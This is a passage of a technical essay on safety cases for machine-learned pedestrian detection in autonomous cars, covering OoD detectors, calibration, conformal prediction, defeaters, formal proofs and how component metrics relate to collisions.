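These rates are closer to a safety requirement than calibration error is, because they measure how many errors get past the safeguard. Developers can compare the remaining error rate with a limit on failures and use it to derive the safeguard's diagnostic coverage. Here the threshold catches about ten of every 12 errors, a coverage of about 83%. The pedestrian network that persistently missed 2% of people needed coverage of 99.5%.

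The experiments also show that a poorly calibrated confidence score can still be useful. One method, learned confidence, trains an extra output to predict whether the network's answer will be right. On CIFAR-10 it was poorly calibrated because it often gave low confidence to correct answers, but only ensembles were better at removing errors while keeping correct answers. Ensembles were also well calibrated, but they require the car to run several networks on each image, seven in these tests.

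Burton's table of countermeasures for a pedestrian detector lists temperature scaling as a remedy for unreliable confidence, measured by the remaining error rate and the remaining accuracy rate. For a detector with two outcomes, temperature scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't change which combinations of the two rates are possible. If the developers keep the threshold at 0.9 and lower all the scores, the remaining error rate will fall because the car rejects more detections. A reviewer should compare the error rates before and after scaling at the same remaining accuracy rate.

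Several assumptions remain even then. The rates weight all errors equally, as Guérin and colleagues' test of OoD detectors does. They are also averages over a test set, so they could hide poor performance at night as easily as calibration error does. Henne and colleagues used handwritten digits, small photographs and German traffic signs, and left unfamiliar inputs to future work. They warn that differences between methods on the digits often amounted to only a few images.

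Henne and colleagues plotted the rates for every threshold on one test set, which is a fair way to compare methods. But a developer who picks the best-looking threshold from such a curve should measure its rates again on new images, since part of its advantage may be luck. At ten images per second, a rejection rate of 23% would also mean more than two rejections per second.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

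Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers, such as "pedestrian or lamp post", and guarantees how often the set contains the truth. Developers take $n$ labelled images that they did not use for training and calculate how badly the true label fits the network's output for each one, for example as 1 minus the probability that the network gave it. To allow an error rate of $\alpha$, they sort these values and take the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as a threshold. With 999 images and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 900th smallest. For a new image $X$, the set $C(X)$ contains every label whose value is no higher than the threshold. The guarantee is

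$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $Y$ is the true label. It holds for any network, however badly calibrated, but a poor network will produce large sets. If the set contains both "pedestrian" and "lamp post", the developers still have to decide what the car should do.

The proof requires the labelled images and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order they could have arrived in is equally likely. This condition fails if the developers collected all their images in summer and the car is driving in winter. Consecutive video images also violate it, because they are correlated.

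Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is an average over all inputs. If 10% of images are taken at night, sets that contain the truth 94% of the time by day and 54% of the time at night still achieve 90% overall. Developers can set a separate threshold using night images, which gives a guarantee for night images as a whole. Doing this for each hazardous condition requires enough labelled examples of it, so developers can't do it for a condition that nobody has identified.

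### A missed person has no score

Henne and colleagues tested classifiers, which give one answer for every image, so every error had a confidence score. A pedestrian detector processes an image of a whole street and reports only the objects it finds. If it misses a person, there is no detection to score, and so none for the fallback to reject.

Calibration tests on reported detections leave out missed people. Suppose one detector finds 980 of 1,000 pedestrians and another finds 700. Both could have a calibration error of zero, because the calculation excludes the 20 people the first detector missed and the 300 the second missed. The remaining error rate also leaves out missed people if testers count only reported detections, and so do conformal sets attached to those detections.

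Many detectors produce low-scoring candidates and discard them before reporting. Some missed people are among these candidates, so developers can detect some of them by lowering the reporting threshold, though this also causes more false alarms. If the detector produced no candidate for a person, the car needs another source of information, such as radar. Testers can count these misses only by starting from a record of the people who were really in the scene.

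## How can the hidden assumptions be found and written down?

An OoD detector can meet its target without making the car safer, and the safety case may contain nothing to alert a reviewer. Engineers have proposed several ways to expose the missing assumptions: confidence arguments, side claims and defeaters, formal proof, and records that software can check. We can try these on an inference from the pedestrian car example: "The OoD detector flags 95% of unfamiliar images, so unfamiliar inputs do not cause unacceptable risk."

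### Four claims behind a test score

Hawkins and colleagues' confidence arguments explain why a reader should believe an assertion. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, worked out what such an argument should contain when the evidence is a test of a learned model. Their inference has the same form as Burton's later one: if a score exceeds its target, the model meets its safety contract often enough. To defend that step, the developers have to support four claims:

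| Claim | What it means for the OoD detector |
|---|---|
| The sample can expose the faults that matter | The benchmark includes images in which the network misses a pedestrian |
| The sample represents the input domain | The benchmark's unfamiliar images resemble those on the car's streets |
| The score correlates with performance of the contract | Detectors with higher scores leave fewer missed pedestrians unflagged |
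| The result extends to the whole domain, including unknown causes of failure | The detector also flags kinds of image that nobody thought to include |

The claim about correlation is the step the safety case left out. The claim about unknown causes is the hardest to support, because no test sample can include conditions that nobody has thought of.

Burton and colleagues applied these questions to a technique that verifies a network's robustness around chosen images. They found it unclear how the technique's settings related to performance of the contract, or how to extend its results to the whole domain. Reviewers therefore have reason not to rely heavily on this evidence.

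Burton and colleagues also looked for evidence against a test set. They trained a small network on street photographs and picked out ten of its internal feature maps that responded to a pedestrian's lower body. On 383 photographs from Munich, these maps were active in 80% to 85% of cases when the legs were visible. When they masked the lower half of each detected pedestrian, this fell to between 5% and 25%. If such a network passed a test on images that include partly hidden pedestrians, developers who only counted missed pedestrians wouldn't learn that it relies on legs, so they wouldn't know to test people standing behind parked cars separately.

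The published figures are for activations, so the experiment doesn't show that the network misses more people when their legs are hidden. Burton and colleagues also chose the maps because they respond to legs, and other maps may compensate. But the result gives the developers a specific doubt to investigate.

*Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) offers a reusable template for confidence arguments. The person writing the argument lists the qualities that the data or model should have, then the activities that ensured each one. For example, they might claim that a model is robust enough because the developers augmented its training data. The template makes it harder to forget a topic, but somebody still has to decide that these qualities are enough for safety and that the activities achieved them.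 Both decisions are asserted inferences within the confidence argument.

### Side claims and defeaters

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes a framework for building safety cases that puts more of this reasoning into the main argument. Every reasoning step should be deductive if possible. If the supporting claims only suggest the conclusion, the safety case's author adds a *side claim* to close the gap, then finds evidence for that claim. Each step also has a written justification of why the claims beneath it are enough, which writers on argument often call a *warrant*. If the author can't yet identify the gap, they add a side claim that "something" is missing and leave it unsupported, so that the step is visibly unfinished.

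Suppose the acceptance criterion lets unfamiliar inputs cause failures in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians. The following claims would make the argument deductive:

1. At most 1% of encounters are unfamiliar.
2. Without the detector, at most 20% of unfamiliar encounters fail.
3. The detector flags at least 96% of those failures in time.
4. After a timely flag, the fallback prevents at least 99% of the failures.
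5. Unnecessary fallbacks cause no failures of their own.

Under the first two claims, failures occur in at most 0.2% of encounters. The detector and fallback together prevent at least 95.04% of these failures, which leaves fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters. The figures are illustrative, but anyone who accepts all five claims must accept the conclusion.

The benchmark score is not on the list. To get from the score to claim 3, the developers would need to add the assumptions that the detector flags failures about as reliably as it flags unfamiliar images in general, and that the benchmark resembles conditions on the road. Writing the argument out also shows that the fallback limits how much a better detector can help. If the fallback worked only 90% of the time, even a perfect detector would leave 2 failures in 10,000 encounters, so further work on the detector would be wasted.

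Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. One measure they suggest is

$$\frac{a - b}{a + b}$$

where $a$ is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and $b$ is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose that a detector which satisfies claim 3 has a 90% chance of reaching the benchmark target, and one which doesn't has an 80% chance. The measure is then about 0.06, so the evidence is almost worthless. In most cases Bloomfield and Rushby would settle for rough judgements instead of numbers. The useful question is whether the developers would expect to see the same score even if the claim were false. For a detector that may share the network's blind spots, they probably would.

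A *defeater* is a stated reason for doubt. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types:

- A **rebutting** defeater gives a reason why a claim may be false. For example, the car failed to slow down for a dummy in a snowy test.
- An **undermining** defeater gives a reason why evidence may be unreliable. The testers may have run the wrong version of the detector.
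- An **undercutting** defeater identifies a flaw in the inference. The detector may miss the same images as the network.

A complaint about an asserted inference is therefore an undercutting defeater.

In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) explain how their software, Clarissa/ASCE, handles these doubts. A reviewer can attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any part of the argument. That part and the claims that depend on it then count as unsupported until somebody resolves the doubt. If an investigation confirms the defeater, the developers must change the system or the argument, or justify accepting the doubt as a residual risk. If the investigation refutes it, the defeater stays in the file as a comment for later readers.

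Their worked example is a newly installed electric light. The argument is that the light is OK because the bulb, switch and wiring are OK. One defeater is the possibility that all three work now but one will soon fail. Investigating it shows that the top claim never specified how long the light should last, so the claim has to be rewritten. A similar challenge to the OoD detector would be to ask which images the 95% refers to.

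The software checks only whether the parts of an argument fit together. People have to judge whether each justification is sound, and the software assumes it is unless somebody attaches a defeater. An argument that nobody has examined can therefore get the same result as one that several reviewers have accepted.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to advanced general-purpose AI and proposes a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) adds a new way to calculate confidence. On Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* page, Rushby describes a function that uses a language model to translate claims into logic, then checks properties such as consistency. The page also reports that a British task force at Arcadia Impact used the framework to restructure and review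 a Google DeepMind safety case about dangerous capabilities in language models.

Automated checking could catch a contradiction between two claims about the detector. But the claim that the detector flags at least 96% of failures may be false even though it is consistent with the rest of the argument.

### What a proof found missing

Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, used a theorem prover to check an argument. Their example is a network that draws a box around each pedestrian in an image. Developers usually score such boxes by *intersection over union*, which is the area shared by the predicted and labelled boxes, divided by the total area they cover.

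This score can rank boxes in the wrong order for safety. A box that covers exactly the left 60% of a pedestrian scores 0.6, but the car may treat the other 40% of her as free road. A box that contains her but is twice as wide and one and a half times as tall scores 0.33, yet a car that stays outside it can't hit her. Cheng and colleagues therefore define a detection as safe if the predicted box contains the whole labelled box.

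To make more detections safe, they add a post-processor, which is software that adjusts the network's output:

1. For each predicted box in the training images that doesn't fully cover the pedestrian's label, calculate how much wider and taller it would have to be.
2. Record the largest ratios. In their example, these are 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height.
3. In operation, enlarge every predicted box by those ratios.

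The first safety argument had two supporting claims. E1 was that the training data faithfully represent the operational design domain, and E2 was that the enlarged boxes cover every labelled pedestrian in the training data. Together, these claims were meant to establish G1, that the enlarged boxes cover every pedestrian in the domain.

Translating the argument into logic showed that E1 and E2 were not enough to prove G1, and that the proof needed two more claims. E3 is that each label in the training data surrounds the pedestrian. E4 is that if box A covers box B, and B covers C, then A covers C. E4 is uncontroversial, but E3 could easily be false. If an annotator drew boxes that cut off people's arms, the post-processor would learn to cover the boxes and not the people. With E3 and E4 added, the prover confirmed that G1 follows.

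The proof depends on a version of E1 that Cheng and colleagues call extremely strong. It states that any relation between the network's output and the image that holds throughout the training data also holds throughout the domain. Taken literally, this can hardly be true of any real data set. For example, the pedestrians in every training image trivially stand in exactly the same positions as in some training image, so E1 implies that the car will never meet pedestrians in a new arrangement. Cheng and colleagues chose this version to keep the example simple, and list replacing it with measurable claims as future work.

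E2 also needs more support than the post-processor can give. If the network draws no box for a pedestrian in a training image, there is no box to enlarge, and E2 is false. Cheng and colleagues designed the post-processor for pedestrians whom the network detects but locates badly, so a full safety case that used it would have to address missed pedestrians separately. The prover can't detect when E2 is false because it takes E2 as a premise.

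The failed proof also exposed a limitation of Dempster–Shafer theory, which some engineers use to combine degrees of belief from different pieces of evidence. An engineer with complete confidence in E1 and E2 might calculate complete confidence in G1. But G1 doesn't follow without E3, so Cheng and colleagues conclude that the calculated figure is at best an upper bound. Rushby (2017) criticizes numerical methods more generally for treating a safety case as a collection of evidence and ignoring the logic that connects it.

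In the OoD example, an attempted proof would fail immediately, because "The detector flags 95% of the benchmark's unfamiliar images" implies nothing about missed pedestrians on the road. The developers would learn from the failure that a premise is missing, but they would have to work out what it is. They could also make the proof succeed by adding a premise as sweeping as E1.

### A record that software can check

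The methods so far produce arguments for people to read. Machine-learning teams may release a new model every week, and nobody will rewrite a long document that often. Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes the Composable Assurance Framework, which attaches safety evidence to software as it moves through development. Its basic unit is a record with six parts, called a Formal Safety Assertion. The OoD detector's record might look like this:

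| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property identifier | Detection.OoD.Recall |
| Description | The detector flags images unlike the training data |
| Metric | Share of the benchmark's unfamiliar images flagged |
| Value | 0.95 |
| Evidence | A hash of the detector's file and the location of the test log |
| Context | The benchmark, camera model and software version |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. The record therefore rules out one kind of bad evidence, a test result from a version of the detector that isn't in the car. Rules then combine records as developers assemble components into a system, and an automatic gate blocks a release that doesn't satisfy the safety policy.

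The rules themselves contain inferences. Zhao gives the example of two voting models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6. A "conservative" rule assigns the pair the lower score, 0.6. But if the models fail on different images, the first on 20% and the second on 40%, both are right on only 40%. On the other 60%, one is right and the other is wrong, so the system's score could be as low as 0.4, depending on how it breaks ties.

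Another example is a language model that looks up documents before it answers. Under Zhao's rule, if the system is "truthful", its data must be certified as accurate and its search function must find the right documents often enough. As written, these conditions are necessary for truthfulness, but the system passes the release gate as truthful once they are verified. That would be justified only if they were also sufficient, and they aren't, because a model can retrieve accurate documents and still answer wrongly.

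Recording a link therefore doesn't justify it. If the developers wrote a rule that the car is safe with unfamiliar inputs whenever Detection.OoD.Recall is at least 0.95, the gate would repeat the original mistake at every release. The framework is more useful once somebody has justified the rule by other means. For example, if the developers had shown that claim 3 holds for one camera, the context entry could show them that the evidence no longer applies when they install a different one.

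### Does stating every assumption remove the doubt?

People who work on these methods disagree about how much a deductive argument can achieve. Rushby (2013), in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, argues that the reasoning in a safety case should approach the standard of a mathematical proof, even if the evidence it starts from is open to question. Bloomfield and Rushby add that doubts can go unnoticed in an inductive step. In a deductive argument, every doubt has to be about a premise, so a reviewer knows where to look.

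Others doubt that learned models allow this. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, point out that machine learning extracts a model from examples inductively, and that uncertainty is inseparable from this process. Burton and Herd report significant debate about whether anyone can make a convincing safety argument at all for functions such as camera-based obstacle detection. On this view, stating every assumption only moves the doubt from the inference to the assumptions.

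The OoD argument shows that both sides are partly right. Its five claims entail the conclusion, but claim 3 is about failures that haven't happened yet, so the developers can only support it with a sample. Suppose a human drives the car while the software runs in the background, and the detector flags all of the first 74 unfamiliar encounters in which the network would have failed. If these encounters are independent and typical of future driving, the developers can be 95% confident that the detector flags at least 96% of such failures. At the rates in claims 1 and 2, collecting 74 such failures would take about 37,000 encounters with pedestrians.

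The developers still have to judge by induction whether those encounters are typical of next winter's. They could add "next winter will resemble the last one" as a premise, but then they would have to support that premise inductively.

Even so, they are much better off than with the original inference. They have replaced a vague belief that the benchmark score matters with a measurement they can plan and pay for. The remaining doubt is narrower, and they can respond to it by watching for unusual weather. Adding the premise that the benchmark is representative in every way relevant to safety would also have made the argument deductive, but they would have gained nothing, because nobody could test that premise without first finding out whether the car is safe. Moving the doubt into a premise helps if somebody can investigate that premise separately from the conclusion.

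The two sides are closer in practice than in their slogans. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that premises are only plausible and allow an inductive step if the author acknowledges it and gives it special attention. Burton co-wrote the formal proof in 2021, then used an explicitly inductive arrow in his own paper a year later. It is sensible to make the steps between claims deductive, as far as possible, and to treat the steps from evidence to claims as inductive. The University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* concludes that developers have to keep monitoring the system in use, because no argument can be perfect at design time.

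### Paperwork and confirmation bias

All these methods add material to safety cases, which are often already long. A team that believes its car is safe could fill in five side claims as uncritically as it wrote the original inference, and the longer document might look more convincing. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern, since the purpose of a safety case is to argue in favour of the system. They respond by requiring people to search for defeaters and record what they find.

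One technique is the *countercase*, an argument that the system's main safety claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a different team write it. This is easier than defending the system because one strong defeater is enough. For the OoD detector, the team could collect cases from test drives where the network missed a pedestrian and check which ones the detector flagged. If the detector failed to flag people in dark coats, the countercase would succeed however good the benchmark score was.

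This reply depends on the quality of the search. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby leave search methods to a separate document. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar and Hunter (2025) say that current practice has no structured search, and they sort defeaters from real cases into seven broad categories that reviewers could start from. But a checklist of past defeaters is likely to be least useful for doubts that are new with machine learning.

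A team can also raise defeaters that are easy to refute and leave the difficult ones out. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) warn that poor documentation makes it possible to game an audit and project false confidence. They reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for recording a defeater. A card for the doubt about shared blind spots would include who raised it, their expertise, the detector version it concerns, the conditions in which it applies, and how severe the consequences could be. It would also describe the remedy (such as an independent radar check), the remaining risk, and what should reopen the question (such as a new camera).

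Cards like this add paperwork, but they could save later reviewers from repeating an investigation, and a rejected objection can be as informative as an accepted one. Little evidence has been offered that these methods help reviewers catch more flaws. Gohar and colleagues demonstrate their cards on two case studies and leave user studies to future work. Bloomfield and Rushby report "some success" in training engineers and managers with their ideas, but do not compare how many flaws people found with and without them.

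## How can the relevance and effectiveness of a technique be tested?

Once the developers have written down the claim that their OoD detector catches missed pedestrians, they can treat it as a hypothesis. They can start by working out on paper which failures the detector could affect. Experiments, whole-car tests and evidence from the road cost more, but each can expose errors that the paper analysis missed.

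### Tracing errors to their causes

Burton's causal model comes with an analysis of a pedestrian detector. Three of its rows, slightly reworded, are:

| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Design-time measure (and metric) | Operation-time measure (and metric) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Lack of robustness | The network is sensitive to minor changes in the input | Adversarial training (robustness to attacks and perturbations) | Robustness certificates (size of perturbation they cover) |
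| Missed pedestrian | Lack of generalisation | Incomplete specification; limited oversight of what the network learns | Balanced training set (coverage of the operational design domain) | Comparison with other sensors (diagnostic coverage) |
| False detection | Lack of generalisation | Operating conditions shift away from the training data | None listed | OoD detection (diagnostic coverage) |

Burton's table lists OoD detection as a remedy for false detections, which is how SMIRK uses it. For missed pedestrians, the table lists a comparison with other sensors. The table is only an excerpt, so OoD detection may still be relevant to missed pedestrians. But developers who rely on it for that purpose should be able to write the row for it, including how flagging an input would prevent the harm.

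Filling in the table doesn't justify the links between its columns. The metrics in the top row measure robustness, but someone still has to show that a more robust network misses fewer pedestrians. Burton asks for a clear correlation between the property, the method of measuring it and the remaining safety-relevant failures.

Burton's table is an *inductive* analysis, which starts from a possible weakness and works forward to the harm. A *deductive* analysis starts from an observed failure and works back. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) did this with simulated collisions of Apollo, an open-source driving system. In one collision, Apollo never detected a deer at an intersection. In another, it detected a pedestrian only intermittently until about half a second before hitting him. Apollo would have passed the second case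 if the test had checked only whether it ever detected the pedestrian.

Developers can test a technique's relevance with little effort by working back from failures. Suppose they examine 100 encounters in which the car lost track of a pedestrian and find that only 12 involved unfamiliar inputs. Even a perfect OoD detector could have prevented at most 12 of these failures. Allowing for sampling error, unfamiliar inputs are probably involved in fewer than 20% of such failures in similar driving. Reviewers should decide which inputs were unfamiliar before they see the detector's flags, or they may define "unfamiliar" as whatever the detector catches.

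### Comparing failures with and without the technique

The experiments that Burton and Herd propose would show how much unfamiliar inputs matter. To test the detector as well, the developers could run a simulated car through the same 2,000 unfamiliar encounters twice, once with the detector's fallback switched off and once with it on. Suppose the results are:

| | Encounters |
|---|---|
| Failed without the fallback | 60 |
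| Failed with the fallback | 45 |
| Failures that the fallback prevented | 20 |
| New failures that the fallback caused | 5 |

Repeating the same encounters shows that the fallback changed 25 outcomes, 20 of them for the better. If the fallback were equally likely to prevent or cause a failure, a split at least this uneven would occur about four times in 1,000. This would be good evidence that the fallback helps in these simulated encounters.

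Preventing 20 of the 60 failures would not yet show that the detector recognises dangerous images, because a car that slows down more often may be safer whatever the reason for slowing. The developers can check this with a third run in which the fallback starts equally often but at random. If the detector had triggered the fallback in 200 of the 2,000 encounters, random triggers would coincide with about six of the 60 failures, so preventing 20 would be much better than chance. If the random version had also prevented 20, perhaps because the car stayed slow for a while after each trigger, the developers could remove the detector and lower the speed limit.

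Published comparisons of this kind exist for other techniques. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) fine-tuned perception models to avoid the errors with the worst consequences, such as placing a truck further away than it is. The paper reports that this also reduced the collision rate of end-to-end driving models, which learn perception and planning together. A lower collision rate is much better evidence than an improved detection score, because collisions are the outcome the safety argument is about. The reduction can be credited to the safety-oriented training only if the comparison model received the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning.

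Another kind of experiment deliberately inserts errors. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated one car following another on a highway and made the lead vehicle disappear from the following car's perception. Disappearances of more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. The controller treated the reappearing vehicle as new and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. In stop-and-go traffic, collisions were less common, but the gap between the cars fell below one metre in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% normally. These figures show how much harm a gap in detection can cause, but not how often a given network would produce one.

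Such experiments can also expose a misleading score. *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) attacked the object detectors of simulated vehicles. Perturbing the input greatly reduced the detectors' precision but only slightly reduced driving safety, whereas an adversarial patch reduced precision mildly but had a significant effect on safety. A developer who ranked the two attacks by lost precision would therefore have prioritized the one that affected safety less.

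### Does a better component score mean safer driving?

A with-and-without experiment tests one technique, but to justify a target score, developers also need to know whether components with better scores generally produce safer driving. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested this in the CARLA driving simulator. They trained eight designs of lidar object detector and kept two versions of each, one from halfway through training and one from the end. They put each of the 16 detectors into the same driving software and drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km in dense traffic. They correlated the detection scores with the number of collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

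| Detection measure | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Change in the end of the planned path | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The correlations are absolute values. Average precision summarises how well a detector finds objects without reporting false ones, and the nuScenes Detection Score also accounts for errors in position, size, direction and speed. When Schreier and colleagues gave nearby objects more weight in average precision, its correlation with collisions rose to 0.955. This makes sense because missing a car directly ahead is more dangerous than missing one in the distance.

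These results are encouraging for developers who use component scores. Calculating the scores took about four minutes per detector, while driving the routes took three days. But several features of the study probably favour a high correlation. Half-trained detectors widen the range of quality, and predicting that a poor detector will cause more collisions is easier than separating two good ones. Schreier and colleagues also calculated the detection scores from recordings of the same drives in which they counted collisions. A developer who uses a public benchmark has to assume that the benchmark resembles those drives. Schreier and colleagues list the use of the same planner for all 16 detectors as an important limitation.

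The two measures based on the planned path did worst, although they are meant to count only errors that affect driving. This is a reason for caution about the many proposed safety metrics. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) rightly objects that standard scores treat all errors equally, and proposes measuring the effort needed to avoid a collision after each error. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) compared nine detectors and found that, in several settings, those with the best standard scores were not the best when dangerous objects counted for more. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives one detection system a higher safety score on simulated rural roads (0.58) than on the KITTI driving data (0.47), but the system's average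 precision is lower on the simulated roads (0.22) than on KITTI (0.37).

A disagreement between two metrics isn't evidence of which one predicts collisions. Schreier and colleagues noted in 2023 that none of the earlier proposals they reviewed had shown that its metric was more closely related to driving performance than average precision was. A metric with "safety" in its name also needs to be tested against driving performance. *EPSM* (2025), which combines errors in detecting objects and lanes, acknowledges that its score cannot guarantee that a vehicle is safe.

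More recent studies look at planners, the software that chooses the car's path. In an *open-loop* test, a planner proposes a path through a recorded scene, and the recorded traffic doesn't react. In a *closed-loop* test, the simulated car follows its own plans and has to live with the consequences. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for planners that other researchers had tested in both ways:

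| Open-loop measure | Rank correlation with closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|
| Distance from the reference path | −0.36 (seven planners, not statistically significant) |
| Avoiding collisions | 0.45 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Progress along the route | 0.83 |
| Combined score | 0.90 |

Every row except the top one covers eight planners. The weak correlation for avoiding collisions depends heavily on one planner, SafeDrive, which had the best collision score but only the fifth-best driving score. Without SafeDrive, the correlation rises from 0.45 to about 0.67.

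Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's result to its caution, which they say incurs penalties for driving too slowly. Their own data fit this explanation poorly, because SafeDrive made more progress in the open-loop test than two planners that beat it in the closed-loop test. They also state that, under the scoring rules used for these eight results, slow driving is reported separately.

The driving score is a poor measure of safety. It multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, and the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is 0.5. A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes its route scores 50, but one that stops safely after 45% of the route scores 45. A low correlation with this score therefore doesn't show that the open-loop collision measure fails to predict collisions. Schreier and colleagues' separate count of collisions is more useful for a safety case.

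*iPad* (2025) found that, among 20 saved versions of a single driving model, those with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed-loop tests. The paper suggests that this happened because the recorded traffic in open-loop tests cannot react to the car as real traffic does. Choosing the version with the best collision score would probably have meant choosing one that drove worse. A correlation measured across different designs may not hold among versions of one design, and development teams most often have to choose between versions.

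### From missed frames to a crash rate

Unlike a correlation, which can rank components, an acceptance criterion limits how often failures may occur. Salay and colleagues give a template for deriving such a limit. They tried it on a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h, using a lidar detector that processes ten frames per second.

They used physics and simulation to find that, in the worst case, a 0.48-second interruption in braking causes a crash. That is five frames. As in the earlier tracker example, these come on top of nine misses in a row, which makes at least 14 in total. The approach lasts at most 55 frames. Salay and colleagues then measured how often the detector missed the vehicle directly ahead, ignored its other errors, and calculated the chance of 14 or more misses:

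| Scene | Test frames | Miss rate | Upper bound (99% confidence) | Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.0000115 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.00206 |

Weighting the scenes by how common they are gives an upper bound of about 1 crash in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes contribute almost 90% of it, even though the detector missed fewer vehicles there, because Salay and colleagues had only 67 crowded frames and the upper bound on the miss rate in those scenes is therefore high. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same miss rate, the combined bound would be about nine times lower. Developers can therefore use the calculation to decide which data to collect next, which they could not do with a single recall score.

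Salay and colleagues' final bound amounts to one crash in about 5,000 km, although it looks tiny when expressed as 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. The conversion uses their assumption that there is an intersection every 500 metres, with a stopped car at each. Several cautious assumptions raise the estimated crash rate, including that every sequence with 14 misses ends in a crash.

The last column assumes that misses are independent, which lowers the estimate. Salay and colleagues concede that this assumption is invalid for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 were missed in every frame, that would add 1 crash per 1,000 approaches, ten times the whole bound.

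They suggest two simulations to check the link between errors and crashes. In one, testers insert the dangerous pattern of misses into random drives and count how many end in a crash. In the other, they simulate random approaches and check whether every crash contains the pattern. If some crashes don't, the developers have overlooked another way for misperception to cause harm.

### How many encounters are enough?

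Direct evidence from the road avoids many of these assumptions, but rare failures make it expensive. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent encounters is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below $p$, the developers need this chance to be at most 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, testers need about 30,000 encounters with no failures. If one failure occurs, they need about 47,000 encounters in total.

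The encounters have to be independent, and thousands of images from one drive are not independent. To account for this, *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) resamples whole scenes rather than single frames when it calculates confidence intervals. Developers also have to restart the count of encounters for each new version of the network, unless they can justify carrying over the old results.

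Testing the OoD detector is even harder. If 0.1% of encounters are unfamiliar, the developers need about 300,000 encounters to collect 300 unfamiliar ones. Suppose the network fails in 20% of those, as in the earlier example, and the detector flags 57 of the 60 failures. Its measured detection rate is then 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 99%, so the developers still couldn't confirm that it catches the 96% they need.

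The requirement is also easier to meet when unfamiliar encounters are rare. If they make up 0.1% of the total, 10% of them can fail without exceeding an allowance of 1 in 10,000. To show a rate below 10%, the developers need only 29 unfamiliar encounters without a failure. But collecting 29 takes about 29,000 ordinary encounters, roughly as many as testing the whole system directly. Focusing on unfamiliar encounters therefore saves effort only if the developers can produce them on purpose.

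### What simulation and operation can add

A simulator can generate 300 people in unusual clothes overnight, label them perfectly and repeat each scene with the detector switched off. This solves the problem of rarity and lets testers compare results with the detector on and off without endangering anyone.

If the developers use a simulator, they have to argue that simulated failures resemble real ones. Burton and Herd warn that if the failures differ, unknown triggering conditions can stay undiscovered. A simulator also contains only what somebody thought to put in it. The developers can test part of this inference by staging, say, 50 scenes with dummies on a closed track and recreating each one in the simulator. If the detector flags different scenes in the two versions, its simulated score is weak evidence of how it will perform on the road. Even if the results agree perfectly, the developers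 still have to estimate from driving records how often such scenes occur.

Burton and Herd propose collecting the remaining evidence after release, through *continuous assurance*. The car starts under restrictions, for example on where it may drive. Its developers record what it encounters and compare this with the assumptions in the safety argument. If the observations support the assumptions, the developers can repeat the safety analysis and then loosen the restrictions. If a new triggering condition appears or the surroundings change, they may have to tighten the restrictions or withdraw the car until they have a new argument. They also have to show that an update which fixes one weakness doesn't make another unacceptably worse.

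Monitoring a car released under restrictions is a sensible way to learn about conditions that nobody foresaw, but it can't justify the first release. The initial restrictions have to make the car acceptably safe on the evidence available at the time. Monitoring can also miss failures that end without a crash. If the car doesn't detect a pedestrian who then steps out of the way, its own records may show an empty road. To learn about such failures, the developers need an independent source, such as radar or a sample of video that people review.

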